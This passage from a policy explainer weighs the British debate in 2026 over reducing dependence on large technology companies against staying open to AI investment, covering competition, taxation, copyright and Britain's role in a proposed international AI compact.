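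### The case for reducing dependence

The compact deals with dangerous AI and would leave Big Tech's market power largely alone. *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026), sent in July by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, treats that power as the main problem. It blames a few companies for lost tax receipts, weak growth and obstacles to climate action, and asks Burnham for a "critical break" with them. It calls this position anti-monopoly rather than anti-technology because, it argues, the monopolies are holding back British innovation.

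Dependence tends to build up through decisions that each look reasonable. A hospital picks the cheapest established cloud service, a council does the same, and a start-up builds its product on the best available model, which is American. After ten years, a handful of suppliers can raise their prices, and an American president in a trade dispute can threaten services that Britain cannot quickly replace. British competitors never grew, because nobody bought from them when they were small. On this view, waiting makes the problem more expensive to fix.

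People who accept this account disagree about the remedy. Competition rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would help at once, but mostly by letting customers move from one American company to another. Public ownership of computing capacity would give researchers and public services an alternative, but a state-owned data centre would still need imported chips. Chatham House favours building national strengths and alliances that give a middle power some leverage. This is slower, but seems more realistic than making everything at home.

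### The case for staying open

Supporters of lighter regulation point to Britain's size. It has no company as large as Alphabet or Microsoft, and most of its gains from AI will come from using the technology well in offices, hospitals and laboratories. If British rules make a product awkward to launch, its maker can launch it elsewhere first, and British firms will get it later than their competitors. Data centres and research teams are also easier to locate abroad than coal mines or ports.

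UnHerd (2026) made this case in July against the sceptics on Burnham's team. It listed Britain's advantages as the third-highest number of "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over $1 billion), the English language, a convenient time zone, good universities, the City of London and freedom from EU regulation. It also doubted that promoting AI had lost Starmer many votes.

Openness may bring influence as well as growth. The AI Security Institute needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release. Burnham could speak to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his committee appearance. A government that had just broken up their companies, or their investors' companies, might find them harder to reach.

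### Where the two sides part

They disagree partly about whether regulation drives investment away. Before the Online Safety Act, a UK parliamentary committee asked three think tanks at a hearing whether the wrong rules would stop big technology companies from locating in Britain. The act has not obviously kept them away. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain. But much of that was for data centres, which the act hardly affects, and nobody knows how much more they might have promised without it. UnHerd's list of Britain's advantages is no better as evidence, because the language, the universities and the City would attract start-ups under almost any rules.

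The effect probably depends on the rule. A company can't easily avoid a 2% tax on revenue from British users by moving an office, since the users stay in Britain. Copyright rules are easier to avoid, because a company can train its model in a country that allows it and then sell the model in Britain. A strict British copyright law would therefore help musicians less than it appears to, unless it also covered models trained abroad.

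There is a separate dispute over who gains, since investment can come to Britain while most of the profit leaves. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, called the 2025 promises "crumbs" from Silicon Valley's table. The Independent reports that he compared them to a single Meta data centre in Louisiana and warned that they would mean nothing if ownership and expertise stayed in America. That goes too far, because a hospital that gets faster scans benefits no matter who owns the software. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues more carefully that a handful of companies have taken too much of the gain so far, and that public pressure could force a discussion about sharing it.

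The Adam Smith Institute would reply that rising productivity makes everyone richer, as it has for 250 years. That is true over the long run, but productivity doesn't determine who gets how much. CEPR points out that governments create patents and copyrights, which may redistribute income upwards. This supports the case for limiting Big Tech's profits, but it is less helpful to the musicians, whose case against the AI companies rests on copyright.

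Britain has some leverage, but the evidence is mixed. It kept its digital services tax in the trade deal despite American hostility to such taxes, and it has the G20 presidency and a testing institute that it can offer to other countries. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham casts Britain as an "honest broker". Other governments will need persuading, since Starmer's government joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an article in Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies among the obstacles to the compact. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which will give other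 governments a more specific proposal to accept or refuse.
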